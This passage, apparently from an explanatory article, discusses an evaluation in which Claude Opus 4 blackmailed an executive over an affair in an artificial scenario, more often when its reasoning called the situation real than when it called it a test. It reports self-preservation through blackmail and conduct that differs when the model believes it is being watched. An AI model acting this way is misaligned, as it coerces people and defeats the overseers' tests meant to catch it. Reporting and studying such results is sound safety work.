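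The scenario was artificial, since it presented the affair to the model and left it few options besides blackmail. It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenario was real. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of runs, compared with about 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real. Alternatively, some runs may have drawn it further into the story, so that it both called the situation real and acted as a threatened character in a thriller would.
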